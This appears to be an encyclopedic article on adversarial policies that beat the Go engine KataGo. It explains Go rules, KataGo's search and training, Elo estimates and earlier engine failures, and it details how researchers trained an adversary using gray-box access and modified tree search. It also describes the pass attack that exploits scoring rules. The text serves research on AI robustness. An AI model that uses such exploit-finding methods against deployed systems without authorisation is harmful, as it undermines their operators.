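# Adversarial blind spots in superhuman Go programs and what players learned from them

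## Go, Go engines and how their strength is measured

KataGo is a free, open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than the best human professionals. In 2022, a group of researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that the adversary won almost all of its games against KataGo, although human novices could beat the adversary. This result conflicts with the usual idea that a player who loses to beginners has no chance against a champion. Understanding how it happened requires some knowledge of the rules of Go, how an engine (a program that plays Go and evaluates positions) chooses its moves, and what an engine's strength rating means.

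### The rules a reader needs

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections, or points, of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along a line, not diagonally, form a chain, and the empty points next to a chain are its liberties. A player captures a chain by occupying its last liberty and then removes all its stones from the board. A chain with one liberty left is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move. Because the stones in a chain share their liberties, a single move can capture a chain of forty stones. Players also use the looser term group for stones of one colour that live or die together, even if they are not yet solidly connected.

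Much of Go tactics concerns which groups can survive, and that depends on eyes. An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that stones of one colour completely enclose. Most rulesets forbid playing a stone where it would have no liberties, unless it captures something. If a group has only one eye, the opponent can fill all the liberties outside it and then capture the group by playing inside the eye. A group with two separate eyes is permanently alive, because a stone played in either eye leaves the other open. A group that cannot make two eyes is dead even while it is still on the board. Strong players usually leave dead stones where they are, because spending a move to capture them gains nothing.

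In an exception called seki, two opposing groups without enough eyes share their last liberties, and whoever fills one exposes their own stones to capture. Both players therefore leave those liberties empty, and both groups live. Another special case is the ko, a shape in which each side could keep recapturing a single stone forever. The rules forbid retaking the stone at once, so a player who wants it back must first play elsewhere, normally making a threat so large that the opponent has to answer. This exchange, called a ko fight, can decide whether large groups live or die.

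Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each player counts their own stones on the board plus the empty points that only their stones surround. White also receives a fixed number of points, the komi (commonly 6.5 or 7.5), to compensate for moving second. After the passes, human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Tromp and Taylor (2014), in *The game of Go*, reduced the rules to ten lines that a computer can apply without this agreement, so an uncaptured dead stone still counts for its owner. KataGo trained on variants of these rules, and Wang and colleagues attacked it under one of those variants.

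Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upward. Professionals have a separate dan scale from 1 to 9. A difference of one amateur rank corresponds roughly to one handicap stone, an extra black stone that the weaker player places before White's first move. The customary maximum is nine stones, and Wang and colleagues judged that a professional who received that many would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or program.

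### How KataGo chooses a move

David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, released KataGo in February 2019. Its design follows DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. DeepMind used AlphaGo Zero to show in 2017 that an engine could surpass human players without studying human games, then extended the method to chess and shogi with AlphaZero.

The core of the engine is a neural network with two main outputs. For a given position, the policy head assigns each legal move a probability that reflects how likely it is to be good, and the value head estimates the chance of winning. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes the input in detail. The input includes the stones, the latest moves and some facts that ordinary code computes beforehand, such as which stones have exactly one, two or three liberties. The network processes the board in many layers, each of which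 combines information from small neighbouring patches. Small patches alone give distant regions little influence on one another, so Wu added "global pooling" layers, which compute averages and maxima over the whole board and feed them back into the local calculation.

The network can play by itself: the program simply takes a move from the policy head. This is what researchers mean by KataGo "without search". For stronger play the program combines the two heads in a Monte Carlo tree search, that is, it looks ahead by building a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. To decide where the tree should grow, it walks down from the current position and at each step picks the move with the highest value of a quantity called PUCT:

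$$\text{PUCT} = \bar v + k\,p\,\frac{\sqrt{n_{\text{total}}}}{1 + n}$$

Here $\bar v$ is the average evaluation of all positions examined so far after the move, $p$ is the policy head's probability for the move, and $n$ is the number of earlier walks that went through it. $n_{\text{total}}$ is the number of walks through all the alternatives together, and $k$ is a constant, 1.1 in Wu's paper. The formula adds a bonus to the average value for moves that the policy head rates as likely and the search has seldom tried. The bonus shrinks each time the search tries the move and grows slowly while the search tries other moves. On the opponent's turns the program applies the same rule from the opponent's side, so the search looks for the best continuation for each player.

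When a walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program includes the result in the average for each position along the path to it. Go programmers call each of these steps a visit and state an engine's settings in visits per move. Once the visits run out, the program chooses a move, strongly favoring those it has visited most. Since version 1.11, released in March 2022, KataGo has used a graph instead of a tree, so different move orders that lead to the same position share results. The literature on the attack still uses the term "tree search".

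The formula gives the policy head considerable control over which moves the search examines at all. A move without visits has no average value yet, so Wu's program uses the average value of the position before the move, less a penalty of up to 0.2. Suppose the policy head gives some move a probability of one in a thousand. Its bonus before the first visit is then 0.0011 times the square root of the position's total visits. If the full penalty applies, the bonus offsets it only after more than 30,000 visits, provided the moves already examined continue to look about as good as the average. An engine that uses a few thousand visits per turn would normally never examine that move.

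### Learning from self-play

KataGo began with random network weights and learned from games against itself. The search makes this possible. Because it looks ahead, the way it distributes its visits over the legal moves is normally a better guide to good play than the policy head's raw output, so training adjusts the policy head towards that distribution. It adjusts the value head towards the actual result of the game. The improved network then guides the next searches, and these supply better targets in turn. Leaving aside some extra terms, training minimises

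$$\text{loss} = 1.5\,\log\frac{1}{q} \;+\; \sum_m t_m \log\frac{1}{p_m} \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The $q$ in the first term is the probability that the value head gave to the game's actual result, win or loss. In the second term, $t_m$ is the target probability for move $m$, which the program derives from the search's visit counts, and $p_m$ is the policy head's probability for the same move. Both terms are smallest when prediction and target agree. The last term keeps the network's weights $w$ from growing too large, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. Wu chose the factor 1.5, which sets how much the game result counts.

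A program that tries only the moves it already rates highly would learn little about the others. During training, Wu therefore mixed random noise, with a weight of one quarter, into the policy head's probabilities for the move about to be played. The program also gave each move that the search had tried a minimum number of visits, then removed from the training target the visits made only to meet that minimum. These methods widen the range of play somewhat, but the training data still consist mostly of positions that arise when KataGo plays itself.

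The value head is harder to train because a whole game yields only one result, a win or a loss. Wu addressed this partly by making the program play faster. On about a quarter of the turns it ran a full search, capped at 600 visits at first and 1,000 later, and only these turns entered the training data. On the other turns the cap was 100 visits and later 200, which let the program finish many more games on the same hardware. Wu also trained the network to predict the final score and who would own each point on the board at the end of the game. If one misjudged region decides a game, the ownership target shows which region it was, while the result alone does not. In shorter test runs that left out one technique at a time, removing the score and ownership targets slowed training the most, with about 1.65 times as much training needed to reach the same strength.

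Wu's main run lasted 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors (GPUs) and produced 4.2 million games. He estimated that it used about 1.4 GPU-years, compared with about 74 for ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero. KataGo still became stronger than ELF OpenGo. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, players began using KataGo for handicap games and for reviewing their own games because it could estimate the score and the ownership of each area. After three major runs on private or sponsored machines, KataGo moved to a public run in which volunteers supply the computing power.

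That run began in November 2020 and was still going in the autumn of 2026, when KataGo's training site listed 1,520 contributors and more than 106 million training games. Version 1.17.0, released in July 2026, was the first official release to support transformers, the network design best known from language models. After version 1.18 came out in August, the public run switched its self-play to the new networks, which the developers describe as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones.

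### Elo ratings and the estimate of KataGo's strength

Nobody knows what perfect play looks like on the full board. Go has roughly $10^{172}$ possible states, far too many to work through, so there is no absolute standard against which to hold a player. Strength has to come from results against other players. The usual tool is the Elo rating, which originated in chess. It gives each player a number $R$, chosen so that the expected score of player A against player B, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, is

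$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 points raises the stronger player's expected score to about 0.64, a lead of 200 to about 0.76 and a lead of 400 to about 0.91. The formula can also convert match results into a rating difference. Wu's program beat ELF OpenGo in 239 of 400 games at 1,600 visits per move. That is just under 60%, which corresponds to a lead of 69 points, plus or minus 36.

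Only differences between ratings are meaningful. To call an engine superhuman, one has to rate it on the same scale as human players, but modern engines rarely play serious games against professionals. In an appendix to their paper, Wang and colleagues linked engine and human ratings in several steps. They took the human ratings from goratings.org, where the top player was then rated 3845. The engine they compared with these players was the strongest KataGo network at the time of their main experiments. Its training took at least 15,881 GPU-days, about thirty times as much compute as the 19-day run in Wu's paper.

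The researchers started from ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30 when searching 80,000 positions, or "visits", per move. They assumed that it would score at least 90% against the strongest human, and so rated it 400 points above that player, at 4245. A later ELF network was about 150 points stronger, which put it at 4395. In Wu's match, the best KataGo network of 2019 had been slightly stronger than this later ELF at 1,600 visits, so they gave it the same 4395 at 80,000 visits. They extrapolated from games among KataGo networks that reducing the search from 80,000 visits to 1,600 lowers that network's rating by about 834 points. They then had the newer network play without search against the 2019 network at 1,600 visits. It won 27 games out of 3,200, which corresponds to a deficit of about 823 points. Subtracting both gaps from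 4395 leaves 2738 for the newer network without search, the level of a weak professional.

From there they added the gains that search brings.

| Player | Estimated rating | Level |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo without search | 2738 | weak professional |
| KataGo, 8 visits per move | 3063 | within the world's top 500 |
| Top-ranked human at the time | 3845 | |
| KataGo, 512 visits per move | 4500 | over 600 points above the top human |

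They estimate that KataGo passes the best human at around 128 visits. At 512 visits, its 655-point lead implies an expected score of about 98% against the world's number one. On these figures, each doubling of visits between 8 and 512 adds about 240 points. The extrapolation for the 2019 network gives just under 150 points per doubling at much higher visit counts. KataGo's developers give a similar range of 150 to 250 points for each doubling of speed.

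The 90% assumption, the starting point of the calculation, is its weakest part. Wang and colleagues concede that 20 wins in 20 games do not fully justify it, because that record is statistically compatible with a true winning rate as low as 83%. Using 83% instead would lower every KataGo figure in the table by about 120 points. KataGo at 512 visits would still be more than 500 points above the top human, so the conclusion that it is superhuman with search would hold.

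The estimate without search has some independent support. On the online server KGS, three accounts running a slightly older KataGo network without search ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th, among players from the European top 100. Online rankings are rough evidence because people concentrate less than in tournaments, some may cheat by using engines, and a human can play a bot many times and adjust to it while the bot stays the same. DeepMind's figures for AlphaGo Zero also support the estimate. Its network without search was rated 3055, close to the 3144 of an earlier AlphaGo version that had beaten Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional.

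All of these numbers also assume that ratings are transitive at high levels of play, as the appendix acknowledges. One number per player can describe results only if, when A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A also usually beats C. This fails in rock-paper-scissors, where no set of ratings can predict who wins. Wang and colleagues needed transitivity at every step of their comparison, since the newest KataGo network never played ELF OpenGo at 80,000 visits or the world's top professional. KataGo's developers include a variety of networks in their own rating games to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but warn that the ratings may still be somewhat too high because the networks play only one another.

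The assumption looks reasonable for ordinary opponents, since the separate checks agree so well. It fails for the adversary, because a rating high enough to explain its wins against KataGo would make it a heavy favourite against every human alive, yet it loses to novices.

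## Weaknesses of Go engines known before 2022

Well before 2022, strong engines had made blunders that people could recognize. Some occurred in matches and others in test games or famous problems, and developers had already fixed several of them in KataGo. These cases also gave players some idea of which engine evaluations to check.

### AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol

In March 2016, AlphaGo, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaGo Zero, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals of his generation. AlphaGo won the first three. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wrote that the program also held a strong position for the first half of the fourth game. Then, at move 78, Lee, playing White, wedged a stone between two of Black's. AlphaGo replied with a mistake and resigned after 180 moves. Michael Redmond,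 a 9-dan professional commentating in English, called Lee's move "really brilliant" in the American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016).

AlphaGo's evaluation did not immediately reflect the mistake. According to WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016), Hassabis wrote on Twitter that the value network's output was about 70% at move 79 and "dived on move 87". The program therefore played for eight moves using a badly wrong estimate. An engine of this kind corrects such an estimate only when its search reaches positions that the network judges properly, and by then it may be too late to recover. Someone who consulted AlphaGo at move 79 would have seen a comfortable lead for Black and would have had to play out the next few moves to discover that the lead did not exist.

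Go players soon asked whether move 78 worked. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a thread on the forum Life in 19x19, one player regretted that Black had a stronger reply, and added that without one, AlphaGo's real mistake must have come earlier. Analysis with later engines supports the view that Black could have held on. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a review by a company that sells game analysis with KataGo, found that KataGo keeps a comfortable lead after move 78.

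Immediately after the loss, Hassabis said, "We're not sure what happened yet" (Inverse, *Why Lee Sedol finally beat Google's AlphaGo at Go*). He also told reporters that the defeat would help his team identify weaknesses to work on (Fortune, *Korean player beats AlphaGo*, 2016). AlphaGo won the fifth game two days later, although a commentator quoted by Hassabis saw another apparent mistake at move 48, again in the middle of the board. The loss showed that AlphaGo had a weakness, but neither its developers nor its opponent could say exactly which positions would expose it again.

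### Ladders and miscounted liberties

Ladders were a more regular problem. In a ladder, the attacker puts a chain in atari and the defender extends it by one stone, giving it two liberties. The attacker fills one, putting the chain in atari again, and the pattern repeats one point further along a diagonal. The attacker captures the chain if it runs into the edge of the board or enemy stones. If it reaches a friendly stone, it escapes and usually leaves the attacker's stones badly overextended. Each side has only one sensible move each turn, so a beginner can see who wins by tracing the diagonal across the board.

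Reading a ladder is awkward for an engine. The outcome may depend on a single stone at the far side of the board, and even global pooling does not directly encode whether a particular stone is on a particular diagonal. Search does not easily make up for this. It needs at least forty visits along a single line to reach the end of a forty-move ladder, and more in practice because it also explores other moves. Even then, the mistaken evaluations from earlier in the ladder still count towards the average.

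ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders, according to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025). Wang and colleagues describe the problem as common to many engines, in an appendix on known failures that draws largely on discussions with David Wu. It was worst early in training and with little search, but still occurred with thousands of visits per move. Wu dealt with it in KataGo by writing ordinary code that reads ladders and marks the stones a ladder can capture. The network receives these marks as part of its input, so it doesn't have to work out the ladders itself.

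Engines also sometimes failed to see that a player could capture something on the next move. The examples known to Wang and colleagues involved very large groups in slightly unusual situations that an intermediate player would have judged correctly. Searching deeper would not obviously help, since the capture was only a move or two away. KataGo addressed the problem by including liberty counts in its input. Such additions work well when a developer knows about a weakness and can write a short program that gives the right answer, but, as Wang and colleagues point out, they don't help with weaknesses that nobody has noticed.

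### The flying dagger opening

A joseki is an established sequence of moves, usually in a corner, that gives both players an acceptable result. Many are short, but Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, named after a Chinese professional, branches into extremely complicated fights. In some variations, a player must find a particular, unusual move to avoid falling behind.

The search may never try the best move if the policy head rates it as very unlikely. KataGo's developers had looked for such blind spots in collections of tesuji, problems solved by a brilliant and often surprising move, and had found positions where the policy head gave the best move almost zero probability. These mistakes are less obvious than a misread ladder. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) notes that the engine's losing choice often looks reasonable to amateurs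 even after they know the solution.

KataGo's developers added a large collection of flying dagger variations directly to its training. Wang and colleagues reported that this solved the problem for KataGo, but that other engines still played some variations poorly. Players studying the opening had reason to compare engines, or at least to enter a suspicious move by hand and analyze the resulting position, so that the search examined the move despite the policy head's low estimate.

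### Igo Hatsuyoron problem 120

The hardest known test for engines was problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a collection of Go problems that Inoue Dosetsu Inseki, the strongest recognized player in Japan, compiled in 1713. The problem starts from a partly filled full-size board and asks for the result if both sides play perfectly. It contains races between huge groups in which a single liberty matters, a rare formation called a hanezeki, and early choices whose effects appear as many as 100 moves later. People had spent years on it and published whole books of analysis without settling the answer.

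Thomas Redecker, a co-author of one of the modern analyses of Igo Hatsuyōron problem 120, had publicized how badly engines did on it. David Wu wrote on Jane Street's blog in 2019 that, as far as he knew, every earlier engine almost completely failed to understand the problem, including his own June version of KataGo. According to the website *Igo Hatsuyōron 120 (2019)*, the engines failed because they had never seen such a position in training, so they needed to train on it specifically.

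Wu did this for a week on 28 GPUs, starting from his strongest network at the time. About 30% of the self-play games were ordinary ones, to keep KataGo good at normal Go, and the other 70% used positions from the problem. Of those, roughly one in six started from the original position and the rest from later positions in human solutions or in lines KataGo had preferred. Wu did not supply the human evaluations or the supposed best moves, but he adjusted the komi in each starting position to what KataGo then estimated was fair, plus a little random variation. Otherwise, one side might have won easily despite losing several points through careless play, and training would have done little to teach the network the precision needed to solve the problem.

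During the week KataGo rediscovered most of the surprising human tactics, though it found one of the strangest, a move known as the guzumi, only in the last few days. It also found three new moves along the main line. The best human solution had Black winning by 3 points, whereas KataGo's line had White winning by 1 or 2. Wu was cautious about this result because in some variations the network's estimates were far from the results he got by playing the line out, and in others it needed at least tens of thousands of visits to settle on the apparently correct move. The release note for the special network, KataGo's *Igo Hatsuyoron 120 Special Net*, warned users not to trust its predicted score on the problem and advised them to vary the komi and watch the estimated chance of winning instead.

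In 2022, *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120*, by the Go player Friday9i, announced the result of a much longer attempt, which involved 11 months of training and help from Redecker and Wu. The new main line ran to 205 moves and ended with White winning by one point. According to *Igo Hatsuyôron 120*, KataGo found it in less than four months, and seven more months of training did not change it, despite several efforts to make the program explore alternatives. The site calls the problem "potentially" solved and says that the analysis may have missed a crucial move. This caution is justified, because a program's answer can be stable without being correct. In 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still described such attempts as not definitive.

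In his post for Jane Street, Wu had already listed large fights across the board and specific unusual shapes as known weaknesses of otherwise superhuman engines, and said that people could sometimes outplay them in such positions. He suspected that fragile learned models and too little exploration during training caused these weaknesses. He also asked whether there was a more general fix than a week of training for each problem.

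### Searching for mistakes systematically

These discoveries depended on someone bringing a suitable position to the engine. Researchers were meanwhile developing ways to search for failures automatically. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, fixed a program's way of playing and trained a second program to do as well as possible against it. The goal was to estimate exploitability, which measures how far a player falls short of perfect play when it meets the opponent best suited to beating it. With a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1, the definition for a Go engine is

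$$\text{exploitability} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[u_B(b_B, \pi_W) + u_W(\pi_B, b_W)\right]$$

Here $\pi_B$ and $\pi_W$ are the engine's play as Black and as White, and $b_B$ and $b_W$ are an ideal opponent's play as Black and as White. The two $u$ terms are the ideal opponent's expected results. Against a perfect engine, they sum to zero.

Go is too large for anyone to calculate the ideal opponent, but any opponent that wins regularly provides a lower bound on a program's exploitability. If the opponent plays each color equally often and wins a share $w$ of its games, exploitability is at least $2w-1$. Timbers and colleagues' method combined learning with tree search and used the fixed program's own policy to predict its replies. Wang and colleagues report that it won 90% of its games against a replica of AlphaZero without search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits. With colors evenly split,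 exploitability was therefore at least 0.8 and 0.3, respectively. Wang and colleagues estimated that the replica with 800 visits was at least as strong as a top-200 professional and might have been superhuman. The replica was proprietary, so ordinary players could not try the method on it.

Lan and colleagues searched for positions that engines misplay instead of training an opponent. They took positions from real games and added one black and one white stone inside settled territory, where neither should matter. They counted a stone as meaningless if an engine using 800 visits judged that it changed the winning chances no more than a pass would. Because this checking engine might have the same blind spot as the engine under test, they also made it evaluate the move that had been best before the change. They counted a success when the engine under test chose well in the original position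 but made a losing move in the altered one.

With 50 visits per move, KataGo failed in this way in 58% of the AlphaGo Zero self-play games tested. Against engines running without search, the success rate exceeded 90%. In one example, KataGo should have killed a large white group, but after the change it saved four of its own stones instead. The policy head had given the killing move such a low probability that 50 visits did not reveal its value. Amateur players who examined a sample of the failures agreed in 90% of cases that the engine's move was obviously inferior.

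Wang and colleagues questioned the realism of this test for two reasons. KataGo's input includes recent moves, so the altered record implied that KataGo had just chosen to play a pointless stone. An opponent who could dictate KataGo's moves would also have much easier ways to win, such as making it resign. The results show that irrelevant details can upset an engine's judgment, but they do not give players a way to exploit this in a real game.

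The same limitation applies to a position that Wang and colleagues later built by hand. Black has several separate columns of stones and can win by joining them all to surround a large white group. Whenever White plays into a gap between two columns, Black connects those two at once, and otherwise Black connects any pair. A person who understands this rule can follow it to the end, but when KataGo plays the position against itself, Black loses 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that the position is difficult because Black must respond correctly every time over a long sequence. Even a player with only a 2.5% chance of going wrong at each of twenty turns would fail about 40% of the time.

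### What set the cyclic weakness apart

Wang and colleagues also list mirror Go as a known weakness. In mirror Go, one player copies the other's moves on the opposite side of the board. Engines have no special training against it, but over a long game a move that is good anyway often happens to break the symmetry, so the copying player wins only occasionally.

Wang and colleagues give three reasons why the weakness their program found, which involves groups closed into a ring, is more serious than those known earlier. It affects top engines even when they search very deeply, it consistently produces a winning advantage, and it does not depend on an exact sequence or board position. Some of the older failures had one or two of these properties. For instance, many engines misread ladders even at thousands of visits, but KataGo had a reliable fix, and the flying dagger required particular variations.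 Ring-shaped groups are very uncommon in normal play, and Wang and colleagues learned that engines misjudged them only after training the program that exploited the mistake.

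## Training a program to find KataGo's weaknesses

To train the adversary, Wang and colleagues combined KataGo's learning method with an attack that some of them had tried on simulated robots.

### Adversarial policies

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model fail, such as a photograph with subtly altered pixels that an image classifier mislabels. Attackers can rarely edit a model's input so directly. For example, a pedestrian cannot change single pixels in a self-driving car's camera image, but can walk in front of the car. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues investigated whether an opponent's behavior alone could make a model fail. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an adversarial policy makes a particular opponent fail using only actions that any player could take.

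Gleave and colleagues tested the idea in four two-player games between simulated robots. Other researchers had trained the victim programs by self-play for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. Gleave's team froze each victim and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's own training. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The original blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner responded with movements that lost the game.

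To find out why this worked, the researchers replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with a constant value. This blindfold raised the ordinary blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%, but the blindfolded runner beat the adversary 99% of the time. The adversary had therefore been winning through what the runner observed. Unfamiliar behavior alone did not explain the result, because opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of these games.

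The attack was less successful in a sumo game, where a robot that falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the adversary beat two other victims only 62% and 45% of the time, less often than ordinary opponents did. The researchers also trained a victim further against its adversary. This protected it from that adversary, but when they repeated the attack they found a new one that won by physically getting in the victim's way.

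None of these robots performed at a human level, and in such games a small change in a victim's movements is often enough to make it lose. KataGo was a much harder target. Go is also adversarial, so self-play should already have exposed any weakness that was easy to exploit. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo for these reasons, expecting that if the attack worked on KataGo, many other systems would be vulnerable too.

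### What the attacker is allowed to do

During a game, the adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training and when choosing its moves, it can also submit any position to the victim's network and read the output, but it cannot read the network's weights. Wang and colleagues call this "gray-box" access. KataGo's weights are public, so the researchers chose this restriction themselves. Someone who can run a copy of a commercial engine but cannot look inside it has similar access. The adversaries in the robot experiments had even less, because they learned only from their victims' actions.

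The victim also stays fixed, as an engine does once its developers have released it. This makes the attacker's problem simpler. In ordinary self-play, both sides keep changing, whereas a frozen victim answers a given position with the same probabilities every time. For Go, the formulation from the robot paper comes down to

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \pi_v(b \mid s_a)$$

The adversary plays move $a$ in position $s$, producing position $s_a$. The victim then plays reply $b$ with a probability given by its policy $\pi_v$, which leads to $s'$, the adversary's next position to move. These probabilities are unknown to the adversary but constant, so the victim is effectively part of the environment, and the adversary only has to learn which moves give the best average result.

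A high win rate alone would not prove that the adversary had found a specific weakness, because a version of KataGo that trained for longer or searched more deeply could also beat the older version by playing better. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured how much computing power the adversary needed and looked for non-transitivity, where the adversary beats KataGo but loses to players KataGo can beat. The adversary's losses to amateurs rule out that the researchers had merely found a way to train a strong player with less computing power.

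### Learning from games against the victim

Wang and colleagues built the adversary from KataGo's own training code, but replaced self-play with what they call victim-play. The adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim, and trains only on positions where it is the adversary's turn to move. Including the victim's turns would also train the adversary's policy head to imitate KataGo.

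The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers with 96 channels each, while the strongest victim's has 40 blocks with 256 channels each. Evaluating one position takes the adversary about 1/48 as much computation. The researchers started the adversary from random weights, partly because copying KataGo's weights would have broken their access rules, and partly because a fresh start seemed more likely to uncover weaknesses than to produce another good Go player.

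At first, the adversary loses virtually every game against a strong opponent, so it learns little from the results. KataGo's ownership target helps because the adversary can learn something about Go from it even when it loses. Wang and colleagues also used a curriculum, a sequence of gradually stronger opponents. KataGo's developers publish checkpoints, which are saved versions of its network from throughout its training. The adversary started against an early checkpoint and moved to a later one whenever its win rate passed a threshold, usually 50%.

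Once the adversary could beat the strongest checkpoint without search, the researchers increased the difficulty by letting the victim search. The longer of their two main training runs had a curriculum of 28 stages. The first eleven used successive checkpoints without search. The rest all used the final checkpoint, with search increasing from 2 to 131,072 visits per move and the threshold raised to 75%. Timbers and colleagues had also increased their victim's search in steps, but had not varied the checkpoint.

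### A search that expects the victim's mistakes

The adversary also uses tree search, normally with 600 visits per move. An ordinary search would work badly because it uses the adversary's own network to predict the opponent's replies and assumes the opponent looks for the best one. That assumption suits self-play, but a trap works only if the opponent misses the best reply, so the adversary's search has to predict what KataGo will actually play.

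The adversary searches for moves with A-MCTS-S, the sampling version of Adversarial Monte Carlo tree search. When it is the adversary's turn in the search tree, the program selects the move with the highest PUCT value, as usual. When it is the victim's turn, the program draws a move at random according to the probabilities from the policy head of the victim's network.

Suppose a trap wins if the victim makes a certain mistake and loses otherwise, and the victim's policy head gives that mistake a probability of 95%. With enough visits, an ordinary search concentrates on the correct reply and rates the trap nearly worthless. A-MCTS-S has the victim make the mistake in about 95% of its simulations, so it gives the trap close to a 95% chance of winning.

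The program also calculates its averages differently. The value of a move $c$ is

$$\bar v(c) = \frac{\sum_x w(x)\,v(x)}{\sum_x w(x)}$$

where the sum covers all positions $x$ that the search has examined after the move, and $v(x)$ is the evaluation of each. The weight $w(x)$ is 0 if the victim is to move and the game is still going on, and 1 otherwise. The visit counts in the PUCT formula use the same weights. Positions where the victim is to move therefore have no influence on the evaluation, which fits the training method, because the adversary's network never trains on them.

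A-MCTS-S almost exactly simulates a victim that plays without search, but it omits KataGo's averaging of its policy over several rotations and reflections of the board before each move. The variant A-MCTS-S++ includes this averaging, which takes up to eight times as much compute to simulate the victim, but it did not win more games.

The model is less accurate if the victim searches, because search may lead it to reject the move that its policy head prefers. The recursive version, A-MCTS-R, instead runs a complete search for the victim at every position where the victim is to move. With matching settings, this reproduces how the victim makes decisions, apart from some randomness in its choice of move. The computation required rises in proportion to the victim's visits. An adversary with 600 visits that fully simulated a victim with one million would need around 600 million extra visits for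 a single move. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their main adversaries with A-MCTS-S and used A-MCTS-R only in certain tests.

### The pass attack

The first successful adversary learned to make KataGo end the game too early. It claimed a small territory in one corner, left the rest of the board to KataGo and scattered weak stones there. KataGo could have captured most of them easily, but it passed instead. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game.

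The Tromp-Taylor rules leave dead stones on the board, so the adversary's stray stones decided the score. They were still inside KataGo's much larger area, so the empty points there counted for neither player. The adversary's corner contained no KataGo stones and counted in full.

This program, the pass-adversary, won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against the strongest KataGo network of the time, which played without search. Its training took 20.4 GPU-days on Nvidia's V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the 15,881 GPU-days that Wang and colleagues estimate for KataGo. The compute comparisons for both training runs use this estimate, which is a minimum. KataGo's developers had documented 6,730 V100 GPU-days for their last major private run. By the end of its public training, the attacked network had been trained on about 2.36 times as much data, so the researchers scaled up the documented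 figure by that ratio. They assumed that the later data had taken at least as much compute to produce as the same amount of earlier data.

KataGo's evaluations in these games were badly wrong. In a sample of 250 games, it passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its value head always gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning, and on average it predicted a win by 134.5 points, when it was one pass away from losing by an average of 86 points. The adversary's much smaller network assessed the same games accurately, so the positions were not too difficult for a neural network to judge. Wang and colleagues suggest that KataGo misjudged them because they were very different from those in its self-play.

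The researchers also wrote several fixed strategies by hand, such as playing random moves as close to the edge as possible, but none matched the pass-adversary. The edge strategy won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search. However, the hand-written strategies usually won because of White's komi, and they almost never won as Black. The pass-adversary won with either color, often by more than 50 points.

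A small amount of search was enough to stop the pass-adversary. Against KataGo with 8 visits per move, it won 15.3% of games with the sampling search and 87.8% with the recursive one. With 16 visits even the recursive version won only 8%, and from 32 visits on the attack no longer worked. The games on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, show why. The site is published by FAR AI, a research organization where several of the researchers worked. KataGo's assessment was right in the sense that it could have captured the stones and won by a wide margin. To avoid losing, it only had to examine what would happen if the adversary also passed.

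### The argument over the scoring rules

The preprint appeared in November 2022, and Go players soon objected that KataGo had not really lost. In ordinary play, both sides would have agreed to remove the stray stones as dead, and KataGo would have won by a large margin. In *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one commenter argued that KataGo's developers had built it for human users and that passing where a person would was sensible. On this view, the researchers had judged its play by a technicality that hardly anyone uses.

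The researchers replied that KataGo had trained under the rules that created this technicality. KataGo's network receives the rules as part of its input, and the researchers had scored the games with KataGo's own code. They had also turned off the optional settings that make it pass early for the convenience of human opponents. In private correspondence, David Wu estimated that these exact rules made up a few percent of the training data, or 10 to 20% counting variants that differ only in irrelevant details. This made them at least as common as any other configuration.

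Much of the disagreement concerned one exception in KataGo's training rules. The rules remove dead stones automatically, but only from "pass-alive" territory, where the surrounding groups would survive even if their owner passed every turn while the opponent kept playing. In a Reddit thread about the paper, the Go player Kellin Pelrine argued that the attack relied entirely on this exception. As he understood it, KataGo had learned that it didn't need to capture such stones, and the researchers had then tested it under rules that required it to.

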